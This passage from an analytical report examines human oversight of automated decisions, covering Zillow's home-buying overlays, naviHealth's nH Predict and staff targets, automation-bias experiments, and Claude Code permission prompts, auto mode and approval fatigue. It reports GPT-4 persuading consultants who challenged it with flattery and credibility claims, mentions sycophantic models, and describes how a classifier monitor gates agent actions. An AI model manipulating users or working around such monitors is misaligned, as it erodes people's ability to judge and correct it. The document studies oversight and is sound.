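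Executives may have seen the acceptance rate and welcomed it. An accountant told Business Insider that management showed little concern as more homes sold at a loss, because Project Ketchup involved losing some money at first to gain market share. On that view, a 74% acceptance rate was a sign that the plan was working. A preferred range has no effect unless someone has decided beforehand what happens when the rate leaves it. Zillow's default was to keep buying unless someone intervened. It could instead have made the overlay switch off in any market where acceptance passed 60% and stay off until a person with no purchase target renewed it.

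### Jaeger v. Zillow

Investors sued Zillow in 2021, after its share price fell 32% in two days. The suit, *Jaeger v. Zillow*, concerns what the company told shareholders, not whether it priced houses sensibly. The investors allege that Zillow credited its growth to better pricing models and strong demand while concealing the overlays.

Zillow denied fraud. The law firm Shearman & Sterling's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* recounts Zillow's argument that it had told investors it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market". KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* quotes a filing in which Zillow's lawyers said the company had disclosed the risks of a new business that "simply did not work out as the company had hoped".

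In December 2022, Judge Zilly let most of the case proceed. At that stage he had to assume the investors' allegations were true, so his ruling does not confirm them. In August 2024 he allowed Jaeger to sue on behalf of everyone who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. He found that Zillow had failed to show that its statements had no effect on the share price. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025. The court wrote that the November 2021 disclosures suggested Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired", but did not decide whether Zillow had misled anyone.

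In June 2026, Zillow asked the U.S. Supreme Court to intervene. The docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026) shows that the court refused on 5 October. A refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but does not decide who is right.

The investors' suit against Zillow was set for trial in September 2027 (Beck, 2026, *Judge Sets 2027 Trial For Zillow Home-Flipping Investor Suit*). On 28 October 2026, Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million in cash without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action over failed real estate venture*). It expects insurance to cover about $48 million. The settlement still needs a judge's approval. If it is approved, there will be no trial to test the employees' accounts of the overlays against Zillow's.

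## Insurance staff measured on agreement with a care prediction

At Zillow, the pricing system overrode the analysts' corrections. Staff at naviHealth, an American company that manages care for health insurers, could still approve more care than an algorithm predicted a patient would need. But according to a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, they risked discipline if patients' stays differed too much from the prediction.

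The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. Some of them need weeks of nursing and rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In articles included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT explain that traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital. For decades nursing homes profited by keeping patients as long as possible, and some billed for care that nobody needed. Insurers therefore had both a legitimate and a financial reason to question long stays. naviHealth offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital in return for a share of the savings. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought the company in 2020.

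### The prediction and the coverage decision

naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of 6 million patients. It then produces a six-page report with an assessment of the patient's mobility and cognitive capacity, an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, the estimate was 16.6 days.

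UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the roles of care coordinators and medical directors in coverage decisions. A coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's stay and uses the prediction to plan the discharge, for instance by arranging help at home, and to help choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies. At each review she may approve more days, but she may not deny them. If she can't establish that the care is still medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, a physician who checks the patient's records against Medicare's criteria and can end the coverage. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

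On paper this favours the patient, because a coordinator can approve care alone but only a physician can deny it.

### What the targets did to the right to disagree

STAT obtained documents showing that naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. The company later narrowed the margin to 1% (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). A news report in the AI Incident Database dates the two targets to 2022 and 2023 and adds that staff who missed them faced discipline or firing. One former case manager, Lynch, told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork. UnitedHealth denies punishing staff for departing from the prediction.

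*Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, calls the 1% figure an "overall target", which suggests an average over many patients. If the target applied to each patient, a prediction of 16.6 days would allow a difference of only four hours, and one extra day would miss it.

An average target seems more reasonable. Suppose five similar patients need 8, 12, 15, 20 and 28 days. A prediction of 16.6 days matches their average exactly but is wrong by more than a day for each patient. A coordinator could give each patient the days they need and still meet the target.

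With real caseloads she would often miss it by chance. The table uses an invented caseload of 100 patients whose needs vary as much as those of the five, and assumes that the prediction is right on average.

| Target | Margin on one 16.6-day stay | Margin over 100 patients | Ten-day extensions that fit, if the other stays average 16.6 days | Chance of meeting the target if every patient gets the days they need |
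|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 hours | 49.8 days | 4 | about 53% |
| 1% | 4 hours | 16.6 days | 1 | about 19% |

Suppose one of the coordinator's patients still cannot dress herself on day 17. The coordinator believes the patient needs ten more days, and can approve them without asking anyone. But under the 1% target, that approval uses up most of the coordinator's margin for her whole caseload. If a second patient needs the same, she must either miss her target or find other patients who can leave early.

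She can also refer the case to a medical director. If the director ends the coverage, the stay finishes close to the predicted date and her average doesn't suffer. The referral also looks conscientious because she has left a hard decision to a doctor. If she argues for more time instead, she may achieve nothing. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued for more time.

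Unlike the account manager in the opening example, who suffered personally for escalating, the coordinator suffers for approving care on her own authority, so escalating is the safer option for her. If a company counted referrals to physicians as a sign of careful oversight, its figures would look most reassuring when its coordinators were most afraid of missing their targets.

The target also makes the tool's accuracy harder to judge. If staff end stays near the predicted date because their jobs depend on it, the prediction will look accurate regardless of what the patients needed. If naviHealth then adds those stays to its database, later predictions will partly reflect the target. STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had not published any study of how well nH Predict performs.

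### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Their complaint cites STAT's investigation, according to Healthcare Dive. The case now concerns eight named patients, and the plaintiffs want to represent everyone who lost benefits through the use of nH Predict since November 2019. Morbey (2026), in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, argues on their behalf that the tool's "recommendations" in practice decided coverage, and that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who did not follow them.

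In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company broke this promise by letting an algorithm decide. The court will therefore not rule on whether each patient needed more care.

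UnitedHealth's answer has stayed much the same since 2023. It says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care, and that only physicians deny coverage, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. It argued that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant to the case because coordinators cannot deny coverage.

The court disagreed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also hand over documents on whether naviHealth designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code. UnitedHealth's argument overlooks that coordinators influence which patients a physician reviews. A medical director could ignore the prediction and still see mainly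 patients who had stayed longer than predicted.

The judge left open whether the tool decides coverage. UnitedHealth's deadline to hand over the documents moved from 30 March to 29 April 2026 (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group still denied nearly all the allegations about the tool.

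### What the appeal and denial figures can show

According to Morbey, appeals by patients or their doctors overturned more than 80% of the prior-authorization denials they challenged. Prior authorization is the insurer's approval before care begins. UnitedHealth denies that the figure applies to its own decisions and says it appears to come from market-wide data.

Even if the figure is correct, it is weak evidence of how often denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, and patients appeal 200 of them and win 160, or 80%. If all the unappealed denials were right, only 0.16% of denials were wrong, but if they were all wrong, the share is 99.96%. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 80% too high an estimate for all denials. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, which would tend to make it too low.

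Few people appeal. The Hospitalist puts the share at 0.2% of policyholders, which may include people who never received a denial. STAT found nearly 150,000 requests to review Medicare Advantage denials in a federal database for 2022, equal to about 0.5% of the programme's 31 million members. Neither figure is a share of denials, so the share of denied patients who appeal could be much higher.

The 80% also concerns admission to care, whereas the reported targets concerned the length of a stay that had already begun.

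An October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations provides evidence that doesn't depend on who appeals. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase coincided with naviHealth starting work for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the tool, and the Senate figures can't separate the tool's effect from theirs. UnitedHealth points out that the investigation also covered other software, including a model for automatic approvals. A higher denial rate also doesn't prove that the additional denials were wrong, given the earlier history of unnecessary stays.

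### Evidence that could settle the dispute

STAT's account of Frances Walter is some evidence against the claim that physicians don't rely on the prediction. Two days before her insurer's denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. But this happened in 2019, at a different insurer and before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and one case cannot establish a general practice.

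The dates when coverage ended would be better evidence. If the predictions were accurate, the dates would cluster somewhat around the predicted day even without pressure on staff. But if they clustered much more tightly when the target narrowed from 3% to 1%, the target would be the most likely explanation, because patients' needs are unlikely to have become that much more predictable in a year.

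UnitedHealth's practices allow two further comparisons. One of its executives declared under oath that, from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-home admission to a medical director. If physicians ignored the reports, denials should not have changed when the practice stopped, provided nothing else changed. naviHealth also reviews requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, where it doesn't use nH Predict. If denials of those requests rose just as fast, the tool was probably not the main cause of the increase. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents on policies at those facilities because they had shown no evidence that the documents would be relevant.

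None of these comparisons would show how many patients lost care they needed. To estimate that number, independent physicians would have to reassess a random sample of cases, including those nobody appealed, without seeing the prediction or the original decision. UnitedHealth Group says it offered the plaintiffs the records of a random sample and received no reply.

### The patient's appeal as a second pathway

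A patient who loses coverage can object even if everyone at the insurer has stayed silent. She has no target to meet and a strong interest in being right. But she has to act while she is ill, and payment stops unless she wins.

Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The care-prediction tool nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the predicted end of her stay, at four o'clock on a Friday, she received notice that UnitedHealthcare had ended her coverage. She could not walk to the toilet, and staff moved her with a mechanical lift. Her daughter made about 100 phone calls and lost two appeals, the second to an outside review organisation. Millam had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000 by the time a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full in November.

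Her appeal succeeded because her daughter had time to pursue it, a legal service helped for free, and she could stay in the nursing home while the debt grew. Walter also won, but she had to spend her life savings while she waited. The head of operations at a New York hospice told STAT that dying patients don't live long enough to see their appeals decided.

Some appeals are much faster. UnitedHealth Group accepts that one plaintiff, Darlene Buckner, won admission to a nursing home two days after appealing. Another, Carol Clemens, learned on 28 December 2023 that her coverage would end on 2 January. That left five days, including a public holiday, to understand the notice and respond. As far as UnitedHealth knows, Jackie Martin's family never appealed.

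Winning an appeal may not protect a patient for long either. Frank Perry received a notice on 10 May 2023 and had it overturned on 13 May. He received another on 15 May and lost both appeals against it. Because the insurer needs to prevail only once, a patient who receives three notices has to win all three appeals. If she had an 80% chance of winning each, she would do so only about half the time.

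Patients may also not know what to challenge. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, told STAT that she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

### Rules on who may deny care

In April 2023, the federal agency that runs Medicare tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage insurers. An insurer must now judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a case before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. Under guidance the agency issued in February 2024, an insurer may use an algorithm like nH Predict to estimate a length of stay, but it may not end care on that estimate alone and must first reassess the patient.

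None of these provisions mentions targets for agreement with a prediction. An insurer would break them if its target led staff to end care without a genuine assessment, but a regulator would have to show that this had happened. UnitedHealth says a physician already reviews the individual records before every denial. A coordinator's target affects an earlier decision, whether to approve more days herself or send the case to that physician.

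## Experiments on AI advice, time pressure and disagreement

We cannot yet tell from the evidence on naviHealth whether staff acted out of trust in the prediction or fear of missing their targets. Experiments can separate such influences because researchers control what advice people see, how much time they have and what they earn, although participants do not risk losing their jobs over an answer.

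### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Under time pressure, people might accept wrong advice more often, or they might make larger errors when they accept it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested both possibilities with 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each expert viewed 20 tissue images and estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells. The estimate matters because some genetic tests are reliable only if the sample contains enough tumour.

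Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they worked on half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real model that did well on about half of the images and made many errors on the others.

An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. The researchers recorded automation bias when an expert answered correctly alone but incorrectly after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted answers (about 7%), 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it.

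The countdown therefore made no difference to how often experts accepted wrong advice, though with so few cases the study could have missed a rise from 7% to 10%. When experts did accept wrong advice, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and individual errors varied so widely that it could easily have arisen by chance.

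The experts did give the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown, and the difference was statistically reliable. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the average weight rose from 0.49 to 0.55. An expert who had estimated 20% alone and then saw the AI's 40% would move to about 30% without the countdown and 31% with it.

The 7% figure is hard to interpret. The 560 answers include many in which this kind of error was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. If, hypothetically, the error was possible in only 140 answers, the experts gave in to wrong advice in 27% of those. However, estimates of tumour cells are notoriously inconsistent, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without its advice.

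The AI also helped. Experts using it under the countdown missed the true percentage by 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 points when they worked alone without a countdown, so relying on it when time was short may have been sensible. But experts moved their estimates across the 25% line to agree with the AI 67 times, and in 38 of those cases they went from a right answer to a wrong one.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that more experienced experts gave the AI's advice less weight. Experts who felt more confident in an assisted answer had tended to give the advice more weight. A reviewer's confidence after seeing AI advice is therefore a poor sign that they have checked it independently.

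The countdown was also artificial. Pathologists usually feel time pressure from a pile of samples to finish, and the researchers acknowledge that people may respond to that differently than to a countdown.

### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues found a stronger effect on how often people accept bad advice, but in only one of two experiments. Participants recruited online solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, with all the necessary information on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

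The researchers measured how often participants gave the AI's answer when it was not the best one. This measure is looser than the pathologists' reversals, because a participant might have reached the same answer alone. To create time pressure, the researchers added a 60-second timer that turned orange and then red, although participants could continue after it ran out.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a timer. When the AI's advice was visible from the start, they followed 51% of its inferior or wrong recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But people who had already worked with the timer kept up the faster pace after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

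The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, with or without a timer. This time the share rose reliably, from 41% to 59%.

| Second experiment (without timer / with timer) | Followed advice that was not the best | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 |
| Advice visible from the start | 41% / 59% | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 |
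| Advice after a first answer | 36% / 44% | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 |

Participants who saw the advice from the start worked almost twice as fast under the timer, and their accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 points for those without advice. But they also began following most of the bad recommendations, which are the cases an escalation pathway needs to catch. A manager who tracked only speed and average accuracy would probably still be pleased with their results.

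Participants who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too, and personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly. The second experiment doesn't show whether time pressure mainly affects these people, because each participant worked either with a timer or without one, so there was no way to compare the same person's behaviour in both conditions.

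Earlier studies of time pressure also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. Part of the disagreement may come from whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people answered first, then saw the advice and had little time to revise, and they usually relied on the AI less. Time pressure may keep people close to the first answer they come up with or see, whether it is their own or the AI's.

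### Professionals and a biased recommendation

Unlike these two experiments, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* gave participants an ethical reason to reject the advice. In this study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants, solving as many sums as they could in five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants, and earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

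One group of professionals decided without AI recommendations. A second group saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly decided for themselves. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. Most participants would have earned more money by following either AI. However, the researchers had trained both AIs on data from the same applicants, so the AIs would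 probably do worse with new ones.

Yet the discriminatory AI still led professionals who used it to choose Italian applicants less often. Professionals favoured women when they had no AI, but not when they used the fair AI. The researchers give differing accounts of how the discriminatory AI affected women. The conference paper reports that it produced a bias against women overall. The detailed results in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), describe it as reducing the existing bias against men, with a bias against women appearing among male professionals.

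People can reject a tool's advice nearly half the time and still be influenced by its bias. Suppose professionals choose between a man and a woman for each of 100 jobs. They pick the woman 53 times on their own, but only 48 times when a tool recommends the man every time. They have rejected the tool's advice in 48% of cases, yet women get five fewer jobs.

Two official summaries give different impressions of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that overseers were just as likely to follow a fair AI as an unfair one. Both statements are accurate, but the second might mislead readers into thinking that overseers followed the advice most of the time.

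Asking the professionals about their own behaviour would not have revealed the problem. Those who used the fair AI rated it no fairer than the others rated the discriminatory one, and people who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it.

The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. The interviewees generally saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. One asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

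These interviews suggest a reason for silence other than the account manager's commission. An employee may recognise that a recommendation is unfair but think objecting is none of her business. But interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common this is, and the experiment had no employer whose wishes participants could follow or defy.

### When the person objects and the model argues back

A person with a doubt may first question the AI itself. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues, examines what happens when people do this. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, where Kellogg is a professor. The researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment.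 They logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 at first produced more statistics and arguments for it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept its original conclusion. When they challenged it further, it responded with a wider mix of claims about its credibility, restated logic and appeals to partnership. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested.

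This differs from automation bias because the consultants doubted the answer and acted on their doubt. In the contract example, the account manager would notice the altered liability clause and ask the agent about it. The agent might fluently explain why such clauses are standard. She would then think an error less likely, although nobody but the agent had looked at the contract. Escalating would also be harder to justify, because she would have to explain to the lawyer why she still disagreed with the agent.

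The published accounts don't show how large the danger is. Walsh's article doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds, or how often this led them to accept a wrong answer. It also describes no comparison group that received neutral replies. The study is therefore better evidence of how GPT-4 behaved than of how well its persuasion worked. The accounts differ on the number of participants too. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants. Perhaps 244 took part in the wider study and 72 challenged the model, but neither account confirms this.

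A model that defends its answer is not necessarily misbehaving, since the answer may be right. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on sycophantic models, which agree with users more readily than other people do. If a model gives way to every objection, the account manager learns as little about the contract from its agreement as the consultants learned about the clothing brands from GPT-4's persistence.

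According to Walsh, the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI system criticise the first one's output. The article reports no test of either. A second model could miss the same error, particularly if it relies on the same information. Still, checking outside the chat makes sense because the agent cannot give an independent opinion on its own work. For the same reason, a question to the agent should not count as an escalation.

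### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

People are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. One remedy is to have them answer first. Swaroop and colleagues tested this in the same puzzle experiments. Some participants chose a medicine before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their choice.

In the second experiment, under time pressure, these participants followed 44% of the inferior or wrong recommendations, compared with 59% among those who saw the advice from the start. Without time pressure, the figures were 36% and 41%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The first experiment found a similar gap under time pressure, but it was not statistically reliable either. The remedy therefore seems most useful when people are in a hurry, which is also when they have the least time for it.

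Under the timer, answering first added 14 seconds to a 41-second puzzle, or about a third. The AI's recommendation was not the best one in 40 of every 100 puzzles. Participants who answered first would follow it in about 18 of those 40, and the others in about 24. Avoiding these six cases takes an extra 14 seconds on each of the 100 puzzles, about 23 minutes in total, or roughly four minutes per case avoided. That is a small delay for a contract that could lose a company $500,000, but the added time would soon become impractical for hundreds of small approvals a day.

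The benefit may also be smaller than those six cases suggest. People who answered first were 76% accurate and the others were 74% accurate, which is not a reliable difference. Some of those who resisted bad advice probably gave a wrong answer of their own, or rejected good advice. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to a recommendation, even when it is right. The results from the pathologists partly support this concern, since they seldom adopted an AI estimate, correct or not, that contradicted their first judgement. But that study did not compare answering first with seeing the advice first.

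It may be better to use the remedy selectively. In an exploratory analysis, people who tended to follow bad advice improved from 55% to 70% on hard puzzles when they had to answer first. People who relied less on the AI did not improve and became slower. A company could therefore require a first judgement on difficult cases, or from particular reviewers, but it would have to identify those cases or reviewers correctly.

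Users may dislike the extra work of answering first, but the evidence for this is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred sycophantic models to less agreeable ones and trusted them more, and argue that smooth interaction removes the friction people need to judge independently. That study did not ask anyone to answer first. Reviewers who resent the step could defeat its purpose by entering a quick guess. The puzzle experiments would not show how often this happens at work, because participants earned a bonus only by performing well.

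A written first judgement also gives reviewers a record of early doubts, an advantage these experiments did not test. If the account manager had to write down her assessment of the liability clause before reading the agent's summary, the log would contain her doubt even if she later approved the contract. A reviewer could then see that she had changed her mind. But she would know that a reviewer might read her assessment, and with a commission at stake she might leave her doubt out.

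### Careers and real deals

The stakes in all these experiments were small or imaginary. The pathologists were unpaid volunteers, and no patient depended on their answers. The puzzle solvers received $7, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each condition. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study earned about €4–6 on average from their choices, and no employer could reprimand them for rejecting a candidate. The consultants analysed a fictional company.

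The experimental setting could bias the results in either direction. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that their experts may have worked less carefully than they would on a real diagnosis, which would exaggerate automation bias. But the experiments could also understate it, because participants could reject the advice simply by choosing another answer, without escalating to anyone or delaying a deal. At work, a person who notices an error may have to annoy a manager or lose a sale to correct it.

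The experiments show how advice and haste change a person's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, but they do not measure another part of the earlier cost model, the personal downside of speaking up. Zillow's analysts had already noticed the high prices, so better detection alone would not have stopped the purchases.

In an experiment closer to the account manager's position, researchers would pay participants for each case they finish before a deadline and plant errors in some of the AI's recommendations. Participants could pass a doubtful case to a colleague, but would risk missing the deadline and losing the payment. The researchers could vary the payment to measure how large it must be before people stop passing on cases they doubt.

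## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Users of coding agents often answer the same kind of question all day, which no one in those experiments had to do. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before running each command or changing each file.

The account manager in the opening example had to decide whether to raise a doubt with a lawyer, even though doing so had drawbacks for her. Claude Code, by contrast, automatically asks the user to approve each action that needs permission. The user can refuse any of them, and the agent waits for an answer. The pathway therefore has a trigger, a recipient with authority and a default for silence, but it works only if the user reads the question.

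### Read, click through or switch off

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code as read-only by default. It could read files in the folder where the user started it, but needed approval to read files elsewhere, edit a file or run a command. A user in a hurry could read each request, approve it without reading, or stop the requests from appearing.

If a session produces 200 permission prompts and each takes 15 seconds to read, the user spends 50 minutes reading them while the agent sits idle. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one of 18 software practitioners interviewed complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. The researchers also surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests, allowing more than one answer. They found that 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved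 by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate because it was self-reported.

Some interviewees connected this to deadlines. One described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." This person would let the agent generate the code, test that it worked and ship it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

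Reading a prompt may not help much either. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever setup.py contains, so the user has to open and understand that file to judge the request.

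The same study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. All the reports describe failures, so they cannot show how often agents that act without asking do damage.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows Python, for example, allows any Python program, including one that deletes the user's files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

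### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users were approving prompts by reflex, though it acknowledged that most of the commands were probably safe.

Like any low override rate, a 3% rejection rate doesn't prove by itself that users are inattentive. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 prompts, five of which are for dangerous commands. The first refuses all five, along with 25 harmless commands she doesn't want. The second refuses 30 at random, which on average catches 0.15 of the five. Both approve 97% of prompts. A reviewer who refused the five dangerous commands and nothing else would approve even more, 99.5%.

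The rise from 93% to 97% also does not show that attention fell. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Users had also been adding rules that removed prompts, which changed the mix of commands they still had to approve. Anthropic does not explain the increase.

Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Users see a plan before the work starts, whereas a command prompt interrupts work already under way. They may also reject a plan simply because they want a different result. The rejection rate therefore shows that users engage with a question about what the agent should do, but not that they would notice a dangerous step inside a plan.

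### The test with planted commands

Anthropic planted dangerous commands to compare people's approvals with auto mode, a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check.

Auto mode lets some actions run unchecked, such as searching files or editing them inside the project folder, where the user can normally reverse a change. Other actions, including most commands, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each one. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders anything the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue its way past a refusal as GPT-4 tried to do with the consultants who questioned it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude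 Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the participant approved it, and approving it had no real effect.

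The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode had allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

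Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the researchers chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the beginning.

Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the result. At the early rate of 17%, testers would still have approved about 874 of the commands instead of 910. Most testers were not examining the prompts closely even at the start, perhaps because they had learned to ignore such prompts before the study.

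The test may make people look worse than they are at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they pay less attention in a controlled environment. It is also unclear how many testers were working software developers, since Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers" but its chart caption describes them as developers. On the other hand, the test may make people look better than they are, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual.

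Anthropic designed the test and sells the product that scored higher. Its article gives no false-alarm rate for either side, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. The company's March article partly fills this gap, reporting that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work.

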